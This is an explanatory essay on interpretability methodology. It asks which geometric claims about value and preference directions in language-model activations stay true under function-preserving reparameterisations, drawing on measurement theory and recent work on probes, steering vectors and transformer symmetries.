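# Which claims about values found inside neural networks survive a change of representation

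## Background: how values are read from a network, and what may change in the description

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. In doing so, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers have started to look in these activations for the model's preferences and values, such as which tasks it picks when it has a choice and which outcomes it ranks above others. They mostly describe what they find in geometric terms. A value has a direction in the space of activations, a change to the activations along that direction has a length, and two values have an angle between them.

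Some claims about values in a network describe the model, while others depend on the coordinates used to record its activations and would be false in other coordinates that serve just as well. We can't tell them apart from the numbers alone. Measurement theory, a field between psychology, philosophy and mathematics, has had a test for the difference since the mid-twentieth century. The test also applies to networks, provided we are clear about what kind of object a "value direction" is, which depends on how people obtain it.

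### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer uses the lists for the tokens so far to compute a correction to each list, then adds it. Researchers call the running total for each token the residual stream. The model uses the total after the last layer to compute a probability for every token that might come next.

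An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) worked mostly with Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google whose residual stream holds 5,376 numbers per token. An activation in that model is therefore a point in 5,376-dimensional space.

Each of those numbers may not represent anything a person would recognise on its own, but combinations of them often do. The best-known example comes from older and simpler networks. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives a result close to "man" minus "woman", as if the same step led from female to male in both pairs. The linear representation hypothesis is the general idea that networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 612 papers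 that used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. The pattern is less consistent than the "king" and "queen" example suggests. One widely used set of word vectors gave the right answer for 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

### From choices to a value direction

Researchers usually start looking for a model's values in its behaviour. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models two descriptions of the state of the world, labelled A and B, and asked which they would prefer, allowing only the letter as an answer. Their list held 500 outcomes, including receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Asking about all 124,750 possible pairs would take many queries, so they used earlier answers to choose the next pair. They also presented each pair in both orders, since a model may favour whichever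 option comes first. The result is how often the model chose each option in a pair, for example the parrot in 80% of trials.

The next step compresses these frequencies into one number per option, its utility. Mazeika and colleagues used a statistical model that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the worth of each option as something that fluctuates from one question to the next around a mean μ with a spread σ, and the option with the higher worth at that moment wins. The probability of choosing x over y is then

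P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. With equal means the choice is a coin toss. If the mean of x lies one combined standard deviation above that of y, x wins about 84% of the time; at two, about 98%. A fitting procedure searches for the means and spreads that best match the observed choices.

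Such a fit can fail, because no assignment of numbers will reproduce the choices of a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues found such cycles in less than 1% of the triads they sampled from the largest models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which uses the same method, reports that all 28 of its fits predicted more than 85% of the choices held back from the fitting. The prediction depends only on the difference between two utilities. Whether that difference also measures how much more a model values one thing than another is a separate dispute.

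Utilities summarise behaviour. To find something inside the network that corresponds to them, Gilg and colleagues had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, which ran from everyday chat requests and competition mathematics to requests for help with crimes, and fitted a utility to each task. They then recorded the activation at the token that closes the user's message, with one task at a time in the prompt. A linear probe ties the two sets of numbers together. It consists of a list w of 5,376 weights and a constant b, and the fitting procedure picks them so that

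w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

comes as close as possible to the utility of the task whose activation is h. Gilg and colleagues call w the preference vector. They fitted it by ridge regression, a variant of least squares that adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights and so discourages the fit from chasing noise.

On tasks outside the fitting set, the probe's scores correlated with the measured utilities at about 0.87, and at 0.83 when the researchers held out a whole topic at a time. In a second model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.87. Because a model's preferences tend to follow topics, a probe might do well merely by detecting the topic. Gilg and colleagues therefore fitted the same kind of probe to the output of a separate network that only encodes a text's content, and it predicted the utilities less well in both cases. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier fitted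 probes for the utilities of their 500 outcomes, and found that the probes' accuracy came closer to that of the utilities themselves in larger models.

Researchers can also get a direction without fitting utilities. They average the model's activations over a set of prompts on which it shows some trait, do the same for a matching set on which it does not, and subtract one average from the other. They then add a multiple of the difference to the residual stream while the model runs and check whether its behaviour changes as expected. A vector used this way is called a steering vector.

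Gilg and colleagues used the weights of their probe, rather than averages, as a steering vector. At layer 23 of Gemma, they added the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other, with strength measured as a fraction of the average activation length at that layer. As the strength went from −0.06 to +0.06, the probability that the model chose the task with the added vector rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99. Random directions of the same length had no effect. In Qwen, a probe that predicted utilities even better barely changed the choices, with a swing of 0.06 compared with 0.94 in Gemma. The Qwen result comes from a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, on a network with a rather different architecture, but it suggests that a direction that is good for reading a preference may be poor for changing it.

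"Value direction" thus covers two things, a set of weights used to compute a score and a displacement added to the network's activations. Both are stored as arrays of 5,376 numbers, and people readily compare them by angle, usually with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Gilg and colleagues refitted their probe five times, each time leaving out one source of tasks, and the refitted probes had cosines of 0.705 to 0.959 with the original. They reported these cosines "in raw activation coordinates", which is an important qualification.

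### What measurement theory asks of a number

Measurement theory studies how people attach numbers to objects and phenomena, and "which qualitative relationships lead to numerical assignments" that reflect their structure (Luce and Suppes, *Theory of Measurement*, 1974). Much of it grew out of a dispute over whether human sensation can be measured. The British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to settle the question in 1932, but its 19 members still disagreed by their final report in 1940, mainly about what "measurement" meant.

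Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed classifying scales by how all their numbers can be changed and still serve the same purpose. The fewer changes a scale allows, the more information its numbers carry. Hardness is an ordinal scale because mineralogists rank stones by which scratches which, and any other numbers in the same order would record the scratching equally well. Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit is an interval scale, on which one may change the size of the degree and the position of zero, by x′ = ax + b with a positive, but nothing else. On a ratio scale, such as length or mass, zero has a physical meaning and only the unit can change, by x′ = ax.

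In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) gave this sorting an exact basis. They start from relations among the objects and require numbers with the same structure. For weights, a balance shows the relations: one object outweighs another, or two objects together balance a third. The heavier object must get the larger number, and the numbers for the two objects must add up to the number for the third. A transformation of the numbers is admissible if the new numbers still represent all the same relations. Doubling all the weights is admissible. Squaring them is not, because objects of 2 and 3 kilograms together balance one of 5, but 4 and 9 do not add up to 25. If the balance showed only which object is heavier, squaring would be admissible too. The type of a scale therefore depends on which relations the numbers represent and cannot be determined from the numbers alone.

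Suppes and Zinnes define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the numbers in it. Suppes had already proposed such a condition in 1959, in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness and Three-Valued Logic*.

The claim that a day at 20 °C is twice as hot as a day at 10 °C depends on using Celsius. In Fahrenheit the same two days are at 68 and 50 degrees, and the ratio is 1.36. Ratios of differences are the same in both scales. Suppes and Zinnes give the example of three days with maxima of 60, 79 and 99 °F, where the first rise is 0.95 times the second. In Celsius the maxima are about 15.6, 26.1 and 37.2, and the ratio of the rises is still 0.95. Comparisons of averages can also survive the change of scale. "The mean maximum in January was higher than in February" is either true in both scales or false in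 both.

Naming the scale can rescue a failed claim. "The Celsius reading doubled" is either true or false. Suppes and Zinnes accept this, but note that such a statement describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of units. If the choice of Fahrenheit were not arbitrary, they add, some meteorological experiment would distinguish it from Celsius, and the discovery would narrow the class of admissible transformations. Physicists made such a discovery about temperature when they found that there is an absolute zero. On a scale that starts there, the warmer day is hotter by a factor of about 1.04. The class of admissible transformations can therefore change with new discoveries, which matters a good deal for neural networks.

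The test's inventors also pointed out its limits. Suppes and Zinnes allow that invariance may be necessary but not sufficient for meaningfulness, since a theory may impose further conditions. A statement that fails the test may still be useful. Stevens conceded that psychologists often get fruitful results by computing averages on ordinal scales, even though this is strictly not allowed.

### Two kinds of vector, two rules

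Converting a temperature to another scale changes a single number, whereas a change of representation for activations can mix thousands of coordinates. In that case, the difference between a probe and a steering vector matters.

Suppose that a second laboratory describes the same network by new activations h′ = Ah, where A is an invertible matrix. Each new coordinate is a fixed mixture of the old ones, and nothing gets lost, because the inverse of A recovers the original list. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, set out what must happen to the two kinds of vector. If the first laboratory adds v to an activation, the second sees A(h + v) = Ah + Av, so the same intervention in its coordinates is Av. A probe has to follow another rule. Its purpose is to give a score, and the score should be the same for the same state of the network. The second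 laboratory therefore needs weights w′ with w′·h′ = w·h for every h. The solution is the inverse transpose of A times w, written A⁻ᵀw, since

(A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah) = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = w·h.

Shopping works the same way. Switching from kilograms to grams multiplies the quantities by a thousand and divides the prices per unit by a thousand, so the bill stays the same. A steering vector is like the list of quantities, and a probe is like the list of prices. A cosine between a steering vector and a probe therefore makes as little sense as an angle between quantities and prices.

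A two-dimensional example shows how a change of coordinates can alter a cosine. Let A = diag(3, 1), which stretches the first coordinate threefold and leaves the second alone. Take the probe w = (1, 1) and the steering vector v = (1, 0). The probe's readout of v is 1·1 + 1·0 = 1, and the cosine between w and v is 1/√2, or 0.71. In the new coordinates, the steering vector is (3, 0) and the probe is (1/3, 1). The readout is still 3·(1/3) + 0·1 = 1, but the cosine is now 1/(3 × 1.054), or 0.32. The angle grows from 45 degrees to nearly 72, although all the probe's scores and the steering vector's effects stay the same.

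The cosine between two probes can also change under the stretch. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so someone might report that the network keeps two values separate. After the stretch they become (1/3, 1) and (1/3, −1), and their cosine is (1/9 − 1)/(1/9 + 1) = −0.8, which looks like strong opposition. If the same two arrays had been steering vectors, they would have become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of +0.8. The same pair of arrays can therefore look independent, opposed or closely aligned, even though the network's behavior doesn't change.

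Using a probe's weights as a steering vector produces different interventions in different coordinates. In the old coordinates, it means adding (1, 1) to the activation. The second laboratory follows the same recipe and adds its own probe's weights, (1/3, 1), which is equivalent to adding (1/9, 1) in the old coordinates. This does not cast doubt on Gilg and colleagues' steering result. They added a particular vector to Gemma's activations and the choices moved, which is a fact about Gemma. Only the step from the probe to that vector depends on the coordinates. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning probes into steering vectors gives matching results under all invertible matrices, except the useless rule that always returns zero. The conversion requires an inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles in a space. Copying the weights over number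 by number amounts to choosing the ordinary inner product of the raw coordinates.

The choice of coordinates can matter even earlier, while the probe is being fitted. Given more examples than coordinates, ordinary least squares on the new activations normally finds exactly A⁻ᵀw. Ridge regression does not, because it penalizes the sum of the squares of the new weights, which in terms of the old ones is w₁²/9 + w₂². This penalizes the first weight a ninth as much as before, so the second laboratory ends up with a different probe. Gilg and colleagues had 4,000 tasks for fitting and 5,376 weights to fit. With so few examples, a great many probes would normally match the fitted utilities perfectly, and the penalty determines which one is chosen. They varied its strength about twentyfold, and the correlation on validation tasks stayed between 0.862 and 0.870. That is reassuring about predictions,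 but it doesn't show how far the direction would turn if one stretched the coordinates, which changes the shape of the penalty as well as its strength.

### Isometries, similarities and affine maps

Stretching by diag(3, 1) is a fairly drastic change, and milder changes do less harm. Yao and colleagues group the usual changes into three nested classes, all of the form h′ = Ah + t, where t shifts every activation by the same amount. The shift does not affect a steering vector, because it cancels when one activation is subtracted from another, and a probe can absorb it by adjusting its constant b.

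Isometries are the narrowest class. They can rotate, reflect and shift the space, but they preserve all distances. A similarity can also scale the whole space by one factor. An affine map can use any invertible matrix A, including one that stretches some directions more than others.

| Class of change | Permitted matrix A | What stays the same | What may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isometries | rotations and reflections | distances, lengths of steering vectors, and everything in the rows below | single coordinates; how far an activation lies from the origin |
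| Similarities | the same, times one positive factor | angles, cosines, ratios of distances, and everything in the row below | distances and lengths |
| Affine maps | any invertible matrix | straight and parallel lines, the dimension of a subspace, whether one subspace contains another, the readouts of a probe | angles; ratios of lengths in different directions |

Under an isometry, probes and steering vectors transform by the same rule, because the inverse transpose of a rotation or reflection is the same matrix. Only isometries let one copy a probe's weights into a steering vector and get the same intervention in either description. Under a similarity, the two rules give vectors that point the same way but differ in length. If all activations triple, a steering vector triples and a probe shrinks to a third. A cosine between a probe and a steering vector can therefore make sense under similarities,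 but the raw size of a push cannot. Gilg and colleagues state the push as a fraction of the average activation length, which corrects for a common factor because both lengths grow together. It does not correct for a stretch or for a shift of the origin from which the activations are measured.

The classes correspond, for vectors, to the scale types for single numbers. In one dimension, the affine maps with a positive factor are exactly the changes that an interval scale allows. With both classes and scale types, it is tempting to make a claim pass by shortening the list of changes it has to survive. If no change to the raw coordinates is allowed, for example, every cosine is meaningful. Yao and colleagues therefore judge the strength of a claim by the largest class under which it still holds. This ranks claims but does not settle how large a class to require.

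Suppes and Zinnes's remark about the weather suggests that a change of description is arbitrary if nothing in the subject matter distinguishes the two descriptions. For a neural network, people disagree about what the subject matter is, and so about which changes a claim about values must survive. If it is the text the model produces, a claim must survive every rewriting of the weights that leaves the text unchanged. But training may have left meaningful structure in the network's particular coordinates, in which case some of those rewritings erase evidence. The way later layers use an activation may also give it meaningful lengths and angles, much as physics supplied a zero for temperature.

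## The view that a claim must survive every change that leaves the model's outputs the same

The strictest view is that a language model is the function it computes, which assigns a probability to every possible next token after every possible text. Many sets of weights compute the same function. No test of the outputs can tell them apart, so on this view they are the same model, and a number that differs between them describes the weights, not the model. For example, a reported angle of 45 degrees between a model's directions for honesty and helpfulness would be a fact about the model only if every other set of weights with the same outputs also gave 45 degrees.

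This view is Suppes and Zinnes's test with the admissible transformations specified. Two descriptions are equally good if they give the same model outputs. The view also has practical support, because engineers routinely rewrite networks. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) rotates a model's activations so that the least important coordinates can be deleted, and *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations to run models on four-bit numbers. Two laboratories can therefore hold the same model in different coordinates, and they would disagree about any value claim that depends on the coordinates.

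Such claims are also easy to manipulate. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, studied a common way of ranking attention heads, the parallel units a transformer layer uses to draw information from earlier tokens. The ranking uses gradients, which measure how strongly the model's error responds to small changes in a head's weights. Kim rewrote trained models so that every prediction stayed the same, then ranked the heads again. Across 66 audits of text classifiers, the old and new top three had a median of one head in common. In one sentiment classifier, pruning by one ranking left an accuracy of 51%, and pruning by the other left 95%. Kim also proves that, under mild conditions, a suitable rewriting can produce any ranking. The same problem affects claims that use gradients to identify which heads matter most for a preference.

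### From any reversible change to a change of weights

John Wentworth's post *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory* is an early and radical statement of the view. Wentworth allows any smooth, reversible change of coordinates at every layer, including curved ones such as polar coordinates, and adjusts the functions between layers so that the network behaves as before. Near any single activation, the only structure left is the rank of the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in one layer affect the next. For example, if a layer of 512 numbers influences the next layer only through a summary of 22 numbers, the rank is 22 in every coordinate system. Over larger regions, topology also survives, such as whether the activations that lead to the same result form a line or a circle.

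A value direction does not survive, because a curved change of coordinates bends straight lines. Wentworth recognised that the requirement rules out a lot. He guessed that low-dimensional summaries would unlock "a bit less than half of interpretability". He also expected sparsity to matter a great deal, but acknowledged that it does not survive, because if every such change is allowed, one can always find coordinates in which a layer looks sparse. He concluded that some restriction on the changes was necessary.

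One reader of the post suggested allowing only changes whose result is still a neural network, and pointed out that statisticians call the resulting ambiguity non-identifiability. Yao and colleagues use a similar restriction. They consider all the reversible changes to a network's weights that keep its output the same for every input, and ask how each one affects the activations at a given place in the network. If a claim is true of one set of weights and false of another that computes the same function, it does not describe a property of the function. They treat surviving these changes as the minimum requirement, though a researcher may demand that a claim also survive changes the architecture does not permit.

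How much the floor excludes depends on the architecture and on where in the network one looks.

### Why the residual stream can turn but not stretch

A transformer layer consists of two blocks, one for attention and one called the feed-forward block. In most current models each block normalises a copy of the residual stream, multiplies it by a reading matrix, applies some nonlinear step, multiplies by a writing matrix and adds the result to the stream:

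h_new = h + W_out · σ( W_in · N(h) )

N is usually RMSNorm. It divides the activation by the root mean square of its coordinates, which is proportional to the activation's length, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. Because W_in comes directly afterwards, one can multiply its columns by the gains and then set the gains to 1. N then only rescales the activation to a fixed length.

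Suppose we multiply the starting vector of every token by a rotation or reflection Q, so that the stream holds Qh instead of h. Q preserves lengths, so N(Qh) = Q·N(h). If we also replace W_in by W_in·Qᵀ, the block computes W_in·Qᵀ·Q·N(h), which equals W_in·N(h) because QᵀQ is the identity. The nonlinear step therefore receives the same numbers as before. If we replace W_out by Q·W_out, the block adds a rotated update u to the rotated stream, giving Qh + Qu = Q(h + u). The same argument applies to every later block. Finally, we multiply the matrix that turns activations into token scores by Qᵀ on the right, which undoes the rotation and leaves the outputs unchanged, even though every activation in the stream has been rotated. Ashkboos and colleagues prove this for networks with RMSNorm.

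The argument fails for a stretch. The activations (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, but applying diag(3, 1) turns them into (9, 4) and (12, 3), with lengths of about 9.85 and 12.37. RMSNorm then divides the two by different amounts. If we undo the stretch afterwards, the first activation is 0.51 times its former normalised value and the second is 0.40 times. No fixed matrix can correct an error that differs from one activation to the next. *KroQuant* (2026) makes the same point in a comparison of normalisations, reporting that only RMSNorm was compatible with a random rotation and that it would not be compatible with a map that changes lengths unevenly. The argument fails for the same reason when we move the origin.

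Another permitted change is to multiply all starting vectors and all writing matrices (with their additive constants, if any) by the same positive number c. The stream is then ch everywhere, and N(ch) = N(h) because the root mean square is also multiplied by c, so every block receives the same input as before. The final scores do not change either, because the model normalises the stream once more before computing them. *FPTQuant* (2025) uses this last fact to rescale the stream for compression. In real code, N(ch) and N(h) differ very slightly, because programmers add a tiny constant under the square root to avoid division by zero.

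For a standard model with RMSNorm, then, a claim about the residual stream must survive every rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling, which are the similarities without the shifts. These changes preserve angles and ratios of lengths, including Gilg and colleagues' measure of a push as a fraction of the average activation length. They do not include the stretch that turned 45 degrees into 72 in the earlier example.

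### LayerNorm

Older models, and some current ones, use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates before dividing by their standard deviation. Subtracting the mean removes the part of the activation that lies along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1). A rotation that mixes this direction with others changes which part is removed. With two coordinates, for example, LayerNorm turns (1, 3) into (−1, 1). Rotating (1, 3) by 90 degrees gives (−3, 1), which LayerNorm also turns into (−1, 1), but applying the same rotation after LayerNorm gives (−1, −1). Only rotations that keep the all-ones direction in place work. Ashkboos and colleagues remove this restriction by moving the subtraction into the writing matrices, which turns the network into an equivalent one with RMSNorm that permits all rotations.

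LayerNorm also allows a change of representation that RMSNorm does not. If every block subtracts the mean from its input, the component along the all-ones direction has no effect and can be changed freely. For example, the steering vectors (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1) have a cosine of −0.5. A change of weights that adds 10 to every coordinate of both gives (11, 9, 10) and (10, 11, 9), which have a cosine of 0.99, while the model's outputs stay the same. Subtracting each vector's mean before comparing steering vectors in a LayerNorm model keeps such changes from affecting the cosine.

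### Gemma 3 normalises twice

Gemma 3, the family in which Gilg and colleagues found their preference vector, departs from the standard design. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), it uses RMSNorm both before and after each block, as Gemma 2 did. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes this as normalising the input and output of each attention and feed-forward layer. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) describes how Gemma 2 normalises the attention block's result, multiplies it by a second set of gains and then adds it to the stream.

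These second gains prevent most rotations. The gain at a block's input is followed by a matrix that can absorb it, but the gain at the output is followed only by the addition. Rotating the update would require a matrix after the output gains, and the architecture has none there. Rotating before the gains gives a different result unless the rotation only renumbers coordinates (with the gains renumbered to match), flips signs, or mixes coordinates with equal gains. Uniform rescaling is still possible because the output gains can absorb the factor c.

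The permitted changes are thus the same ones that Sweeney (2026) finds for ordinary models in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, where he chooses to consider only rotations that leave all gains in place as separate numbers. He proves that only renumberings with sign flips qualify if no two coordinates share the same gains at every layer, and he found no such pair in the five public models he checked. Without his rule, an ordinary model's gains can be moved into the reading matrices, which permits all rotations again, but Gemma 3's output gains cannot be moved elsewhere.

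A claim such as "forty coordinates carry half of the preference vector" would then pass the strict test in Gemma 3 and fail it in a model without output gains. This odd result exposes a weakness in the view. One could add a fixed rotation after each of Gemma's output gains. The new network would give the same outputs with all its activations rotated, though it would no longer be a setting of Gemma's own weights. Someone who thinks that only outputs matter has no reason to reject this change. But the same reasoning readmits Wentworth's stretches and curved coordinates, since those networks also give the same outputs. Counting only rewritings within one architecture is a reasonable convention, but "same function, same model" does not by itself justify it. For a model like Gemma 3, it is prudent to require that claims survive all rotations anyway.

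Angles within one residual stream are safe on either count. If Gemma and the refitted probes of Gilg and colleagues were rotated together, the reported cosines between the probes would stay the same. Claims about single coordinates are much less secure. Sweeney computed steering vectors for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, and then renumbered the model's coordinates and flipped signs at random. When the vectors were changed in the same way, they steered the model as before, to within three parts in a hundred thousand. On average, almost none of the ten coordinates with the largest entries kept their numbers. A claim such as "The sycophancy neurons are 17, 203 and 841" would therefore be true of only one of the two copies.

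### Queries and keys can also stretch

Attention decides how much one token draws on another by comparing two short vectors. Each head computes a query q = W_Q·x for the token that is looking and a key k = W_K·y for the token it might look at, and takes the product q·k as the score. Only this product reaches the rest of the model. Replace W_Q by ΛW_Q and W_K by Λ⁻ᵀW_K, where Λ is any invertible matrix, and

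(Λq)·(Λ⁻ᵀk) = qᵀΛᵀΛ⁻ᵀk = q·k.

Queries and keys are related in the same way as steering vectors and probes, or quantities and prices, so the stretch diag(3, 1) is allowed here. No inner product on queries survives all these changes. Yao and colleagues show this by doubling all queries, which multiplies every inner product between them by four. An inner product that survived would have to equal four times itself, so it would be zero for every pair of queries.

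Most current models use rotary position embedding, which rotates pairs of coordinates in the query and key by angles that depend on the positions of the two tokens, so the score also depends on how far apart they are. The matrix Λ must now be compatible with all these rotations, which leaves only a rotation and a scale factor for each pair of coordinates. According to *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), the number of free parameters falls from the square of the head's width to the width itself, or from 16,384 to 128 for a head 128 numbers wide. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) describes the same reduced set of changes. These changes can still alter the angles between vectors, because each pair can have its own scale factor. Gemma 3's normalisation of queries and keys does not prevent this if, as is usual, each has its own gains, because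 the query gains for a pair can double while the key gains halve.

A similar freedom applies to the vectors that an attention head collects from earlier tokens, because the matrix that writes them to the residual stream can be adjusted to undo a change to them. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists any invertible map as such a change, chosen separately for each head. So the model's function fixes the angles between a value direction and other directions in the residual stream, but not in a single head's output before the writing matrix.

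### What a complete claim about a value has to state

Yao and colleagues propose that every claim about a representation should specify four things. The equivalence group G is the set of changes that count as mere redescription. The object is the kind of thing the claim concerns, such as a displacement, a probe, a direction without length or a subspace, together with the rule by which it changes. The procedure F is the method that computes the object from activations. The predicate P is what the claim asserts of it. If φ stands for the activations and g for a permitted change, the claim has to satisfy two conditions:

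F(g·φ) = g·F(φ) and P(g·m) = P(m).

The first requirement is that computing the object in new coordinates must give the same result as computing it in the old ones and then converting it. The second is that the assertion must be true of the converted object exactly when it is true of the original.

For example, a paper might claim that a model's directions for honesty and harmlessness lie within 30 degrees of each other, where each direction is a difference of average activations. The object is a pair of directions, and the procedure for finding them meets the first condition under every affine map, because averages and differences convert in the same way as the activations. The predicate is an angle, which meets the second condition only under similarities. The whole claim therefore survives only similarities, which is enough for the residual stream of a standard RMSNorm model but not for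 a query.

A claim based on a probe can fail the strict test because of how the probe is fitted. If all activations grow by a factor of c, the weights that give the same predictions shrink by a factor of c. A ridge penalty of fixed strength then penalizes those weights c² times less, so the fit changes. Uniform rescaling is a permitted change, so a ridge probe fails the test unless the penalty's strength is set in proportion to the overall variance of the activations.

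Spelling out the object can also show that one finding is really two. Yao and colleagues discuss a well-known study of how chat models refuse harmful requests. The study computes a single vector, adds it to activations in one experiment, where its length matters, and removes the component along it in another, where only its direction matters. Both interventions work, and the study cites both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues object that the two interventions concern different objects, so the joint conclusion needs stronger assumptions than either experiment needs on its own.

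Their proof that no rule turns probes into steering vectors under all invertible maps is easy to follow in two dimensions. Let the probe be w = (1, 0), which reads off the first coordinate, and suppose a rule assigns it the steering vector (a, b). Doubling the second coordinate leaves the probe unchanged, so the rule must return the same vector. But converting the old vector to the new coordinates gives (a, 2b), so b = 0. Adding the first coordinate to the second also leaves the probe unchanged, but it converts the vector to (a, b + a), so a = 0. The rule can therefore return only the zero vector.

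Fixing an inner product rules out both of these changes. In the residual stream, the ordinary inner product passes the strict test because all rotations preserve it. Cosines also pass if the coordinates are weighted by a matrix computed from the network's own activations or weights, because that matrix would rotate with the stream. The test therefore allows several different angles between the same two values but provides no way to choose among them. The causal inner product, discussed in a later section, is one attempt to choose.

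Yao and colleagues also list common quantities and the widest class of changes that each one survives. The table below applies their list to claims about values. The last two columns follow from the derivations above.

| Claim about a value | Quantity behind it | Widest class it survives | Residual stream with RMSNorm | Queries and keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's ratings of these tasks vary in only four independent ways | exact rank | affine maps | survives | survives |
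| The honesty direction lies inside the subspace for moral judgements | containment | affine maps | survives | survives |
| Two value directions have a cosine of 0.8 | angle | similarities | survives | fails |
| Three principal components hold 90% of the variance across value prompts | ratios of variances | similarities | survives | fails |
| Tasks the model likes equally have neighbouring activations | order of distances | similarities | survives | fails |
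| A push of length 8 reverses the choice | length | isometries | fails, unless stated relative to a typical activation | fails |
| Ten coordinates carry the preference | sparsity along the axes | renumbering and sign flips | fails | fails |

The claims in the top rows survive the most changes of representation, but they are often the least informative. For example, measured activations contain noise, so their exact rank is nearly always the maximum possible. A useful claim about rank ignores small variances, so it belongs with the ratios of variances further down.

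### An experiment with rewritten models

Parallel analysis, a method for deciding how many principal components of a data set are more than noise, can fail in principle. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, tested whether it fails often enough in practice to matter. The version he studied shuffles each coordinate separately across the data points, which preserves the spread of every coordinate but destroys the correlations between them. A component counts as real if its variance exceeds what 95% of the shuffled data sets produce.

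Rotation leaves the variances of the real components unchanged, but it changes the variances of the individual coordinates, and the shuffled data depend on those. Suppose all points lie on one line with variance λ. If the line runs along a coordinate axis, shuffling only reorders the points, so the shuffled data also have a component with variance λ and the method finds no real component. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate has variance λ/2. The shuffled data then have components with variance of roughly λ/2, and the method finds one real component because its variance is still λ.

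Karasan proves that a better shuffle would not help. A method that builds its reference only from the data cannot simultaneously preserve the distribution of every coordinate, behave consistently under all rotations, and remove the correlations. If it preserves each coordinate's distribution in every rotated coordinate system, it preserves the distribution along every direction. Those distributions together determine the joint distribution, including the correlations.

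Karasan tested five open models with between 0.5 and 1.7 billion weights, four with RMSNorm and one with LayerNorm. The task came from retrieval, where a system looks up passages to answer a question. He used a score based on parallel analysis to judge whether a passage from a financial filing, scientific paper or encyclopedia article contained the evidence for an answer. He rewrote each model with five random rotations that its architecture permits and checked that its outputs stayed the same. Five models, five rotations and three subject areas make 75 comparisons, each on 100 passages.

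In the median comparison, the number of components changed for 79% of the passages, and the verdict on whether the evidence was present changed for 26%. As a control, he left four of the models unrotated and repeated the shuffling with new random numbers. The median share of passages with a changed count was 6%, and none of the 1,200 verdicts changed. In another run he did not rescale the coordinates, so the real variances were exactly the same before and after rotation, but 1,141 of 1,200 counts still changed. Two alternative scores that use only distances and angles changed by less than one part in ten million, and they separated the two kinds of passage about as well as the original score.

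The 26% probably overstates the effect of rotation a little. Karasan set the threshold for a verdict on the original models and kept it after rotation. The counts mostly fell, so some verdicts may have flipped only because the scores shifted as a group. Choosing which of two matched passages contains the evidence needs no threshold, and the median reversal rate for those choices was 10%. The counts also changed modestly, by a median of 2 components out of about 39. Still, rotation caused all these changes without affecting what the model does.

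### Steps in value probing with the same flaw

Several steps researchers can use to find a value direction treat coordinates one at a time in the same way, though Karasan did not study values.

Before fitting a probe, researchers often standardise the data by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. Karasan notes that standardising and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then standardising. The order matters for a ridge probe because penalising the weights on standardised coordinates amounts to penalising s²w² for each original weight w, where s is the standard deviation of its coordinate. If two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 3 and 1, the first counts nine times as much in the penalty. After a 45-degree rotation, both standard deviations are about 2.24 and the two weights count equally, so the probe finds a different direction. Dividing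 all coordinates by the same number avoids this problem.

Sparse probes depend even more on the choice of axes. They penalise the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most weights to zero and leaves a short list of coordinates. The probe (1, 0) has a sum of 1. Rotating the activations and the probe together by 45 degrees turns the probe into (0.71, 0.71), which gives the same scores but has a sum of 1.41. The penalty favours directions along the given axes, so in a rotated copy of the model the method would tend to pick a different direction.

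Some significance tests also depend on the choice of coordinates. Shuffling each activation coordinate separately to estimate how well a probe would do by chance repeats the mistake in Karasan's example. So does testing each coordinate for a correlation with the model's utilities and counting the significant correlations, since a rotation can concentrate a preference in one coordinate or spread it over thousands. It is safer to shuffle the utilities among the tasks and leave the activations unchanged. Random steering vectors, which Gilg and colleagues used as a control, also avoid the problem if their directions are uniformly distributed, because a rotation doesn't change that distribution.

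### Whether surviving the test is enough

A claim can survive every permitted change and still be unimportant. Gilg and colleagues' probe for Qwen gives the same scores in any coordinates, yet steering with it hardly changed the model's choices. Invariance rules out one kind of error about a value, but it takes experiments to find out whether the model uses the probe's direction.

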